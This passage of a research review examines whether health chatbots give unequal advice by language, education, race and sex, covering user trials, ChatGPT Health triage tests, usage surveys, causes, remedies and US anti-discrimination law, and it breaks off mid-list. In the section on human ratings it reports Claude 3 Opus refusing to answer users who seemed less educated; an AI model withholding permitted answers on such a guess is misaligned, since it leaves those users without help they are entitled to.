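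Using different types of judge for different languages can reverse the ranking. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored Gemini 2.5 Flash's English answers to 30 open-ended health prompts, while human experts scored its answers in the other languages. The model scored 0.44 in English, 0.54 in Yoruba and 0.68 in Swahili. Because the judges differed, these scores cannot be used to compare English with any other language, even though English appears to be the worst.

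### Writing in one's own language or in imperfect English

A Zulu speaker can ask a health question in Zulu or in whatever English she knows. She can describe her symptoms precisely in Zulu, but the model may perform poorly in that language. The model performs well in English, but her wording may be unclear or suggest that she has little education. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested neither choice, since they varied the user's biography but not the question.

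None of these studies compares writing in imperfect English with writing in a first language for the same patient. ChatGPT-5.2 lost 12 to 17 points on general-knowledge questions that imitated the English of French and Arabic speakers, while the five commercial models in the test by Chen and colleagues lost 6 to 13 points on medical questions in Zulu. The tests differ too much to show which choice is better, but they give no reason to assume that imperfect English is safer with a strong model. With a model like Qwen3 32B, which got 30% of the Zulu questions right, English is probably the better choice. The patient would then also have to understand the reply in English, a difficulty that none of these tests measures.

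## Studies of real users and released products

Real users have to decide what to tell the model and what to do with its answer, and some may find either step harder than others do. Most of the experiments so far involved neither step.

### A randomized experiment with the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people work out what is wrong with them and where to get care. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten invented scenarios, written as if the illness were the participant's own. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain.

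Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions that led to their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Naming any one of the listed conditions counted as correct.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web before it answers) or a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the website of the National Health Service. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

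| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants did much worse than the models they were using. In all three groups that used a model, fewer than 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% chose the right level of care. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of up to about 48%.

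Participants therefore missed relevant conditions for two reasons. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only about 69% when they relied on participants' descriptions. Participants then left many correct suggestions out of their final answers. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

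### How the user's description changed the answer

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, either in reply to the model's questions or on their own. Small differences in wording could also change the advice greatly. Two participants sent very similar messages about the symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

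Patients may not know which symptoms matter, so doctors ask questions to fill in what they leave out. A chatbot that asks too few questions leaves users to decide what to mention. People with less medical knowledge or weaker English may find this harder, so a chatbot could give them worse advice even if it always gave the same reply to the same message. Tests with paired prompts cannot detect this kind of gap, because the researcher decides what both prompts contain.

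The experiment does not establish whether such a gap exists. Its main results do not separate participants by education, English fluency or ethnicity. The supplement reports results by sex, and tests whether education, fluency and experience with chatbots confounded the comparison between groups. These tests help make the comparison between chatbots and search engines fair, but they do not measure whether chatbots help some kinds of users less than others. Everyone in the study also had to speak English.

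A breakdown would reliably detect only large gaps. If people with little education gave a fifth of the 600 responses in one group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 14 percentage points in naming a relevant condition. Combining the three chatbot groups would lower the detectable gap to about 8 points. Bean and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers can do this analysis.

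A repeat of the experiment used GPT-4o to play the participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, and struggled with different scenarios than people did. These differences are a reason for caution about tests that rely on simulated patients, such as *DischargeBench*.

All three models date from 2024. Newer models have more knowledge and may generate better questions, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether this will help real users.

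### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Between January 9 and 11, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave it 960 prompts. Clinicians had written 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. The researchers then made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by changing four things:

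- whether the patient was Black or White
- whether the patient was a man or a woman
- whether the patient mentioned misleading reassurance or alarm, such as a friend who said it was nothing serious
- whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as limited insurance

ChatGPT Health had to choose whether the patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Three physicians set the correct answers, and half of the vignettes had only one correct answer.

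The most quoted result is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses. Those 64 responses covered only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. In one asthma response, it identified an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

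Ramaswamy and colleagues separately tested stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and ChatGPT Health did not under-triage in any of its 128 responses. Across all six illnesses, it under-triaged in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Both figures depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither is a general error rate. A referee in the journal's *Peer Review File* argued that the added cases made the product look better than the original ones had, and that the product needed more testing on emergencies. The referee also objected that 960 prompts are not 960 separate tests if the variations hardly change the output.

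When patients could safely stay at home, ChatGPT Health advised too much care in 95% of responses if it had only their symptoms and history, but in 34% if it also had objective findings such as test results. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer test results to enter, so they may more often be advised to pay for a visit they don't need. In emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised too little care in 56% of responses with the objective findings and 47% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

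### Race and sex in the ChatGPT Health results

Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 19 of 112 responses for Black patients (17.0%) and 16 of 112 for White patients (14.3%). At least 33 of these 35 errors involved the two emergency illnesses. The results for sex were similar to those for race.

The study was far too small to rule out a modest effect. The researchers report that their data are compatible with anything from about 8 points less under-triage for Black patients to about 14 points more. The upper end is slightly larger than the gap in cardiac referrals between Black women and other patients in the experiment by Schulman and colleagues. The researchers would need roughly 2,900 responses for each race to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2.7 points, if the responses were independent. They would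 also need many more illnesses, because repeating the same two emergencies would show little about other illnesses.

In the ketoacidosis vignette that included laboratory results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged four of the eight versions with a Black patient and one of the eight with a White patient. With so few versions, a difference at least this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time if race had no effect (p = 0.28 on Fisher's exact test).

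The paper describes ChatGPT Health as "showing resistance to sociodemographic biases". The data do not support that description because, as the paper acknowledges, its intervals do not exclude clinically meaningful differences. The data also cannot show that ChatGPT Health improved on the general-purpose models that Omar, Soffer and colleagues tested, whose output varied with race and other labels. Obstacles to care, such as limited insurance, also had no significant effect, but that estimate is just as imprecise.

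Only what other people had said about the symptoms had a clear effect. In vignettes where two levels of care were reasonable, these comments raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. About half of the changes were toward less urgent care, and nearly all stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable.

### Objections to the test

The main published criticism is about the format of the prompts. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, 2026) point out that the prompts made the product choose one of four letters, barred it from asking clarifying questions and told it to use only the information in the message. They tested five other models because ChatGPT Health was not available to them in Australia.

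In the clearest experiment, each model responded to an asthma attack scenario 25 times when it had to choose a lettered option and 25 times when it could answer freely. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 replies with the forced choice and in all 25 without it. The count rose from 6 to 25 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 0 to 25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two Claude models answered correctly every time in both formats. Across 17 scenarios, accuracy was 63.6% with exam-style instructions and 70.1% with messages like those a patient might type.

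This is good evidence that a forced choice can make a model look more dangerous than it is, but it does not show that the format caused ChatGPT Health's failures. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the original study's prompts for the two emergencies, with only symptoms and history, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 16 variants of each. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged the same asthma vignette in 15 of 16 variants. The format was the same, so something about the product must have contributed, possibly its underlying model, which Ramaswamy and colleagues list as the smaller GPT-5 mini. Removing the exam-style instructions from the original prompts also made some models perform worse.

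Fraile Navarro and colleagues used language models to write their scenarios and judge the free-text replies. Even with the more natural messages, about 30% of the recommendations were wrong.

OpenAI made a similar objection. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company added that people use the product over several messages and can answer follow-up questions and add context. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that real users describe their symptoms less clearly than clinicians do, so actual performance is unlikely to be better.

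Both arguments are plausible, and neither side has tested the product with real patients. In the study by Bean and colleagues, participants could send as many messages as they liked and still did worse than the models alone, so conversation doesn't necessarily solve the problem. But the study used older models, and a product that asks good follow-up questions could do better. Equal care depends less on the average result than on whether follow-up questions help the people who give the least information at first.

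### Questions that users wrote themselves

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study published by OpenAI, tested whether ChatGPT treats people differently because of their names. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. The researchers collected 1.1 million English prompts from paying users, most of them from late 2023. They generated new replies to each prompt with different names in the user's profile, chosen to suggest a man or a woman who was Asian, Black, Hispanic or White. Health was one of nine subject areas, and its tasks included identifying symptoms and giving medical advice.

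GPT-4o then scored the replies of GPT-4o mini on nine qualities, including accuracy and completeness. The scores did not differ significantly by gender or race. This is reassuring about the effect of names in general, but less so for health advice, because the comparison used a random sample of chats on all subjects. If 5% of chats were about health, and accuracy was 4 points lower for one group in only those chats, the overall gap would be only 0.2 points.

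The researchers did find small differences in style. When GPT-4o compared pairs of replies, it judged the reply to the woman's name to be in simpler language 52.1% of the time and to have more context 48.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. People often disagreed with GPT-4o about which reply was simpler, so users might not notice the difference.

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that changing only the name leaves out differences in how people write and what they ask about. Every name came with the same message, so the study cannot detect the effect of plain wording that Xu and colleagues measured. Newer models have replaced those in the study.

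*Calling Doctor GPT*, a smaller study at Penn State, collected 212 prompts about real and imaginary health concerns from 34 students, faculty and staff. Participants also submitted the answers from a model of their choice, such as ChatGPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nine board-certified physicians judged 76.2% of the answers accurate. Answers were more accurate when prompts were very specific or between 60 and 250 characters long, which again suggests that the quality of advice depends on how a person asks.

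These prompts are not entirely natural, because the participants were competing for prizes and wrote some prompts from a doctor's perspective. Most of the prizes were for accurate answers, but one was for the answer most likely to cause harm. The university's account doesn't give results by user group, and a sample of 34 people from one campus could not support useful comparisons between groups. The participants also included few, if any, people with little education, a group that received worse answers in other experiments.

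### Who relies on chatbots for health advice

The harm from a bad answer depends partly on whether the user has anyone else to ask. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports, 34% of US adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, such as finding the cause of symptoms or understanding test results. The survey covered 3,488 people:

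| Group | Use chatbots for health |
|---|---|
| Asian (English speakers only) | 56% |
| Hispanic | 39% |
| Black | 35% |
| White | 29% |
| Four-year college degree | 44% |
| Some college | 34% |
| High school or less | 23% |
| Upper income | 48% |
| Middle income | 33% |
| Lower income | 28% |

The typical user is therefore better educated and better off than the average adult, but the size of this difference depends on how use is measured. In May 2026, KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, asked 2,480 adults about use at least once a month. Overall, 29% reported it, up from 17% two years earlier, and the share was about three in ten across income and education groups.

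Poorer users are more likely to turn to a chatbot because of the cost of care. In an earlier poll of 1,343 adults, from February and March, KFF (2026) found that 19% of people who had used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. The figure was 32% among users with household incomes below $40,000. If about three in ten lower-income adults use chatbots for health, roughly one in ten does so in large part because of the cost of seeing a provider.

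In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report on a survey of more than 5,500 adults from late 2025. Among recent users in households earning less than $24,000, 32% had used AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. Among all recent users, 21% had turned to AI because a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past, and 14% had skipped a visit because of what the AI told them.

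In KFF's earlier poll, uninsured adults were more likely than insured adults to have used AI for mental health advice in the past year (30% versus 14%). Black adults (21%) and Hispanic adults (19%) were also more likely to have done so than White adults (12%). KFF found no difference by insurance or ethnicity in use for physical health advice. Texas 2036, a policy group, gives KFF's combined figures for physical and mental health as 40% of uninsured adults and 31% of insured adults.

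In their test of ChatGPT Health, Ramaswamy and colleagues also wrote 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and a banner with a crisis line appeared for only four of them. One man in the vignettes said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 variants that described only his symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results. Even if the banner fails equally often for everyone, it will fail more people in the groups that use chatbots most for mental health.

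Equally accurate answers can also do more harm to a group that is less likely to get follow-up care. Suppose that 20 of every 100 answers are wrong in each of two groups, and that a doctor corrects the error if the user later sees one. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second see a doctor, 8 errors per 100 answers remain uncorrected in the first group and 12 in the second. In KFF's earlier poll, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health later saw a provider about it, as did 42% of those who had used it for mental health. KFF breaks these figures down by age but not by income.

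All of these surveys are from the United States, so their findings may not apply to countries such as the UK, where cost is less of a barrier to seeing a doctor.

### Missing data on outcomes

None of these studies tracked what happened to patients after they took a chatbot's advice. Bean and colleagues used invented illnesses, Ramaswamy and colleagues used invented patients, and the surveys rely on what people remember. When the editors of *Nature Medicine* asked for data on actual use of ChatGPT Health, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that none were available for their evaluation. Lawsuits against OpenAI describe harm to particular people, but individual cases cannot show whether one group suffers more harm than another.

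To measure outcomes by group, researchers would need to know what the chatbot told each person, who that person is, and what care and diagnoses followed. The chatbot's company has the conversations but may not know a user's ethnicity or education, and the diagnoses are in hospital records. Researchers could link conversations to hospital records for volunteers, then compare how long patients from different groups waited to seek care for the same emergency. Volunteers may differ from other users, and people who never reach a hospital would be missing from its records. People without insurance or a regular doctor are the most likely to be missing, and a wrong answer may harm them most.

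## Causes of the gaps and attempts to close them

Researchers have proposed several causes of the unequal answers: training text that misrepresents who gets which disease, human ratings that reward agreeable answers, models' inferences about their users, and too little training on the language patients use. The evidence for most of these is indirect, but researchers have changed the inferences about users inside models and seen the answers change.

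### Training text

A language model learns which words tend to occur together, so text that links a disease with the wrong group could teach the model the same error. To look for such links, *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) examined the Pile, an open collection of 825 gigabytes of English text, and counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for six racial and ethnic groups and three genders. "White" was the most common racial term near 87 of the 89. The researchers then measured the probability that various models assigned to sentences stating that patients with a disease usually belong to a given group.

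The best test came from Pythia and Mamba, two model families trained only on the Pile. Their rankings of the groups barely correlated with real US rates for the 15 diseases with usable national data. They did not match the text of the Pile well either. The models put Hispanic people second to last for almost every disease, while in the text Indigenous people held that place for 86 of the 89 diseases. For gender, larger models followed the text less closely than smaller ones. The rankings were usually closer to the text than to real rates, so the text probably has some influence, but word counts do not predict what a model will learn.

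The measurements also have problems. The counts include phrases such as "white blood cells", because filtering them out would have taken too much computing. The real rates are cases per 10,000 people in each group, which do not show who the patients "usually" are. If a group makes up 1% of the population and gets a disease at twice the rate of everyone else, it accounts for only about 2% of patients. A model that ranks White patients first could therefore be right about who the patients usually are and still score badly.

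Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen1.5 did no better against the real rates, and further training on human preferences or medical text did not correct them. These models are all old now, but outsiders can't repeat the count for current commercial models. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) points out that developers rarely disclose their training data.

Models can also repeat specific false claims from their training text. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) found in *How does my language model understand clinical text?* that a noticeable share of documents in major training collections support disputed medical claims. Such documents are a plausible source of the race-based kidney formula that Omiye and colleagues got from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

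### Human ratings

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on human ratings. People compare answers, and the training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Raters who believe a misconception may prefer an answer that repeats it. If the model also learns to associate such ratings with users who seem less educated, it could give those users less accurate answers.

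Poole-Dayan and colleagues credit this idea to Perez and colleagues (2022), who found that models endorse more misconceptions when the user seems less educated. The earlier test compared only "very educated" with "very uneducated" users, on the TruthfulQA questions, and used models that were not publicly available. It also lacked a baseline with no description of the user, so a gap could mean either that less educated users got worse answers or that educated users got better ones. Poole-Dayan and colleagues added this baseline and found that less educated users got worse answers.

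That confirms the drop but not the explanation, because Poole-Dayan and colleagues did not retrain a model on different ratings. The explanation also fits only some of the results. It would account for false answers that match popular beliefs, but much of Claude 3 Opus's drop came from refusing to answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the ratings may have taught Claude to avoid misinforming people, so that it withheld answers when a user seemed unlikely to know the subject. Neither explanation accounts well for the accurate but less complete answers that models gave to plainly worded questions. Training copies of one model on ratings from people with different levels of expertise would be a direct test.

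### Guesses about the user

Models may also adapt their answers to a guess about who is asking. *DAIQ* (2025) audits whether models assign a gender or race to people whose questions contain no such information, and provides some evidence that the assigned identity then affects the reply. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that a model may infer low expertise from plain wording and simplify the medical content along with the language, but their experiment did not measure what the models inferred.

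Researchers can test such guesses more directly by changing values inside a model. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. With an open model, researchers can overwrite some of these numbers, leave the prompt unchanged, and see whether the answer changes.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, edited the internal activations of OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to change the gender of the patients it described. Before the edit, 94% of the patients it described with multiple sclerosis were women, compared with about 76% of people with the disease in the United States. The researchers recorded the activations for the word "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male", doubled them, and copied them into one middle layer while the model was processing the name of the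 disease. Every patient the model then described was a man. Race was harder to change because the model represented it in several layers.

The researchers next used the method on a medical judgment. They took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, replaced the words that revealed gender, and asked OLMo whether each patient was at risk of depression. It answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with "female" activations than with "male" ones, and about 8 points more often with "Black" activations than with "White" ones. The summaries were the same each time, so the change in activations must have caused the difference. The test had no correct answers to compare against, so it cannot show which patients the model misjudged.

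In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) examined what models associate with racial identity. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can try to interpret. In Google's Gemma 2 models, they found a feature that responded to both "African American" and "incarceration". Strengthening it made the models write about Black patients and could also bring out harmful associations. Their attempts to reduce bias with such features had mixed results.

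Models store information about race in more than one place, which makes the gaps harder to close. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, gave three small open models sentences from clinical notes that contained only indirect cues to the patient's race, such as a language or a country, and asked them to name the race. Llama 3.1 8B labeled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. When the researchers reversed the effect of the units most closely linked to explicit labels such as "Asian", this error disappeared, and the model labeled about 80% of the affected patients correctly. Reversing the units linked to languages and countries removed only part of the error. The strongest setting caused another of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, to fail to name a race in 63% of cases. Hu and colleagues corrected guesses about race and did not test whether the same units affect diagnosis or treatment.

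*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) studied non-medical recommendations by comparing conversations with and without a demographic cue in five models. An internal signal correlated with how much the recommendations changed, with correlations as high as 0.87. Removing the signal for a cue often worked better than instructing the model to ignore demographics, and largely preserved the model's general abilities. *Reading Between the Prompts* used a similar intervention to correct stereotyped guesses, steering models toward the identity that users had stated.

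Together, these experiments show that a model's internal representation of a person can change its answer. Outsiders cannot inspect or change a commercial chatbot's activations, so it is still unknown how much of the gap in its advice comes from such representations.

### Unfamiliar language

Models may also struggle with patients' language because medical exams and textbooks are in clinicians' language. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal found that models do better with clinical jargon that appears more often in training text. Much of the jargon in real clinical notes rarely appears in that text. The same could be true of patients' metaphors and home remedies, but the study did not cover them. Rare terms may also be harder for other reasons.

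Singh and colleagues, who measured the drop in accuracy when patients tell their own stories, found that the same models answered better after rewriting the patient's story in clinical language. The models therefore had medical knowledge that they failed to apply to the original story, so the difficulty seems to lie partly in interpreting patients' own wording. Testing whether exam-style training caused this difficulty would require changing the training.

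One possible cause of the gap is that models memorized the exam questions in MedQA, the source of the cases. This would give the clinical voice an unfair advantage because it is closest to the original wording, and the advantage should appear mainly in cases from MedQA's training part. The gap was 9.7 points in the training part and 9.0 in the test part, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some memorization remains possible, however, because only 139 cases came from the test part, which is also public.

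### An instruction to keep the medical content

The easiest remedy is an instruction placed before every conversation. Xu and colleagues wrote one with medical experts. It told models that differences in how users express themselves should change only the language of an answer, not its medical substance. For users who write simply or vaguely, it required models to explain in clearer steps without leaving out key facts, risks or next steps. It also banned stock disclaimers and referrals without an explanation.

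The researchers then repeated all 4,320 prompts with each of their five models. Lower scores are better:

| Model | Omission score before | Omission score after | Change in actionability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.32 | 2.14 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.25 | 2.12 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.95 | 2.88 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.30 | 2.27 | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.16 | 2.21 | −0.05 |

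The omission score fell by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen. These percentages understate the improvement because the best possible score is 1, not 0. The amount above 1 fell by about 14% for Claude and about 10% for Qwen.

The averages combine technical and plain questions, so they don't show whether the gap between the two narrowed. Claude's answers to plain questions had been 0.15 points worse than its answers to technical ones. If the instruction improved both by 0.18 points, plain questions would now get slightly more complete answers than technical questions did before, but the 0.15-point gap would remain.

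DeepSeek's omission score rose by 0.05 points. Its answers got worse on 892 prompts, improved on 683 and stayed the same on the other 2,745. On one prompt about bone loss after menopause, the new answer had clearer next steps but dropped the bone-density threshold for osteoporosis.

The instruction itself may be part of the cause. For simple, low-risk questions, it told models not to add complex explanations of mechanisms. All of the questions in the experiment were low-risk, and the omission score penalizes a missing mechanism, so a model could lose points by following this rule closely. Xu and colleagues also suspect that the instruction's constraints conflict with the way DeepSeek follows instructions, but they tried only one version of the instruction.

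### Leveling up and leveling down

A gap can narrow because the answers to the worse-off group improve, which is leveling up, or because the answers to the better-off group deteriorate, which is leveling down. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, the gap is accuracy with the clinical voice minus average accuracy with the two patient voices. A remedy therefore narrows it by:

reduction in gap = change for patient voices − change for clinical voice

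The researchers tried several remedies. These are the averages for 11 of their 12 models, leaving out OpenBioLLM-8B, which could not reliably produce the rewritten accounts:

| Method | Clinical voice | Patient voices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 points |
| Instruction to ignore the patient's voice | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 points |
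| Both of these | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 points |
| Rewriting as a clinical vignette first | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 points |
| Extracting the facts into a form first | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 points |
| Form, reasoning agent and medical tools | 53.5% | 49.5% | 4.0 points |

The instruction to ignore the patient's voice removed 14% of the gap, almost entirely by lowering accuracy with the clinical voice, which fell by 1.3 points. Accuracy with the patient voices rose by only 0.1 points.

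The gap fell from 9.8 to 4.7 points when the account was rewritten first. Accuracy rose by 3.9 points with the patient voices and fell by 1.2 with the clinical voice, so about three-quarters of the reduction came from better accuracy with the patient voices. For the shopkeeper with dementia, only 2 of 11 models chose the right diagnosis from his cultural account, compared with 8 after it was rewritten.

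Extracting the facts into a form with fixed fields narrowed the gap almost as much as rewriting did, but only because accuracy fell more with the clinical voice (8.1 points) than with the patient voices (3.2 points). The most elaborate system, which added a reasoning agent and medical tools, had the smallest gap but the lowest accuracy, so comparing the methods by gap alone would be misleading.

It is less clear whether rewriting or step-by-step reasoning is better. Both gave 58.6% accuracy with the patient voices, which describe illness in a patient's own words, but step-by-step reasoning left a larger gap because it also improved accuracy with the clinical voice. That does not seem to be a drawback for a chatbot that advises one person at a time. A gap matters more in triage, where patients compete for a doctor's time and a model's errors can push one patient behind another. Singh and colleagues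 suggest combining the two methods but did not test this.

Rewriting introduces its own errors. The researchers had told the models to add nothing, but 34% of the rewritten patient accounts gave a specific age that was not in the original, typically about 8 years off. A vital sign, test result or dose the patient had not mentioned appeared in 29% of the rewritten socioeconomic accounts and 19% of the cultural ones. Each medically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 1 percentage point. The rewrites also lost 16 to 19% of the clinical facts in patients' accounts, compared with 4% for the clinical voice, and this loss largely explains the remaining gap.

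Part of the benefit of rewriting came from the design of the test. After rewriting, the model received the exam's own question, whereas before it often had only the patient's version. In the 207 cases where both patient accounts already contained the exam's question, rewriting narrowed the gap by 3.3 points, compared with 5.6 in the other cases. Rewriting still helped in those 207 cases, but the headline figure somewhat overstates the benefit.

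### Removing identity from the input

Deleting identity labels looks like a more direct solution. If two vignettes differ only in the word "Black" or "White", deleting the word makes them identical, so any remaining difference between the answers is noise.

Real records and messages contain cues besides explicit labels. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Adam and colleagues, in which models could still detect a patient's race from clinical notes after the explicit mentions were removed. One patient in the notes that Hu and colleagues used needed a Spanish interpreter, and models represent such indirect cues partly through different units than they use for explicit labels. Removing labels would also leave the effects of plain wording and emotional tone untouched.

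Removing more of the text loses information the patient needs. If a hospital deletes the mention of an interpreter, a model can't suggest booking one. If it deletes the mention of a pregnancy, the model may recommend a drug that is unsuitable in pregnancy. Even a missing age can lower accuracy. Each patient account without an age in figures added 2.1 points to the gap that Singh and colleagues measured.

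To hide patients' cultural and economic background, the researchers told the models to leave herbal teas, home remedies and delays caused by cost out of the form. Omitting these details can make the advice worse, because some herbal products interact with drugs, and a patient who can't afford a clinic needs different next steps from one who can. The completed forms kept 72 to 73% of the facts in the patients' accounts, compared with 81 to 84% for the rewrites, and accuracy was 7.1 points lower. These differences can't be attributed to removing background alone, because the forms also lost other details, such as negative findings and types of scan.

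A more careful approach would remove only details that are irrelevant to the question, which might mean removing race but keeping sex. Deciding what is relevant to each question is hard to do in advance for an open-ended chatbot. Removing the influence of race inside the model would avoid editing the text, but Yan and colleagues found that how well one attribute could be removed while preserving another varied with the model and the attribute. A deployer that removes identity details from the model's input should still keep them in a separate record so that it can measure whether the answers are equal across groups.

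### Tests before release

A hospital or company that builds on someone else's model usually can't retrain it or change its activations. It can still compare answers before patients see them. A reasonable test set would have a checklist of required content for each question and would include:

- technical and plain versions of the same question
- symptoms in a clinician's words and in a patient's own words
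- the languages and scripts that its patients use
- harmless paraphrases and repeated runs, to measure the noise
- questions whose right answer depends on identity, such as those about drugs in pregnancy

The last kind can catch a remedy that makes answers equal by deleting warranted differences.

Deployers should look at accuracy and completeness for every group as well as the gap, as Singh and colleagues advise for accuracy. One possible rule is to accept a remedy only if it helps the worst-served group and lowers no other group's score by more than one point. On the averages above, step-by-step reasoning would pass. Rewriting would narrowly fail because it lowered the clinical voice's score by 1.2 points, and the form would clearly fail. A deployer that expects mostly patients' own accounts might reasonably allow a larger loss for the clinical voice.

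A developer also has to run the test on the model it plans to release, because the same remedy can have opposite effects on different models. Rewriting raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy with the patient voices by 7.0 points and cut its gap from 13.1 to 3.7 points. Ministral-8B's accuracy fell by 2.6 points with the patient voices and 4.8 with the clinical voice, so its gap narrowed only because accuracy fell more with the clinical voice. OpenBioLLM-8B's overall accuracy fell by 38 points. These are all small open models, so the results may not carry over to leading chatbots.

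A model's explanation of its own answer cannot replace comparing answers. Ahsan and Wallace warn against relying on such explanations to determine whether a clinical model used race. If a deployer rewrites patients' accounts, software can check whether each age, dose and test result in the rewrite also appears in the original. Singh and colleagues recommend restricting the rewrite to values in the original and keeping the patient's own words visible, so the clinician can notice an invented fever or a missing symptom.

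## What law and regulators require

US federal law prohibits discrimination on a short list of grounds, mostly by organizations that receive federal money. It has no general rule that a health chatbot must give everyone equally good answers, so many of the quality gaps that researchers have measured are not unlawful. The main provision is Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has issued regulations under it, including one on clinical decision tools. The department's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces them.

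### Who and what Section 1557 covers

Section 1557 applies to health programs that receive federal financial assistance, to HHS's own programs and to the insurance marketplaces created under the Act. The regulation, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024), lists hospitals, clinics, doctors' practices, pharmacies and insurers among the organizations it can cover. In 2024 HHS began counting payments from Medicare Part B, which pays for doctors' visits, as federal assistance. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) concludes that any provider or supplier receiving Medicare payments is now covered.

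A company that offers a chatbot directly to the public may not be subject to Section 1557. The regulation's definition of assistance excludes procurement contracts, so selling a model to a federal agency does not bring the seller under the law. An HHS grant for a health project could bring that project under it. The law can therefore apply to a model when a hospital offers it on its patient portal, but not when a patient uses the same model through the company's own app. People who use a chatbot because they can't afford a doctor's visit are more likely to use the company's app.

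Section 1557 protects people on six grounds: race, color, national origin, sex, age and disability. Several of the cues that changed models' answers in experiments are not among them:

| Feature of the patient or message | Protected under Section 1557? |
|---|---|
| Race, sex, age, disability | Yes |
| Limited English | Yes, as part of national origin |
| Dialect | Possibly, as a linguistic trait of a national origin group |
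| Sexual orientation | Yes, under the regulation's definition of sex discrimination |
| Gender identity | Not under the regulation, since a 2025 court ruling |
| Religion | No |
| Income, housing, education, health literacy | No |

The general ban also covers any combination of the six grounds, so it can apply to a gap that affects only Black women.

### Duties when using decision tools

The regulation on decision tools is section 92.210 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It has three parts:

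- Covered organizations must not discriminate on any of the six grounds through their use of "patient care decision support tools".
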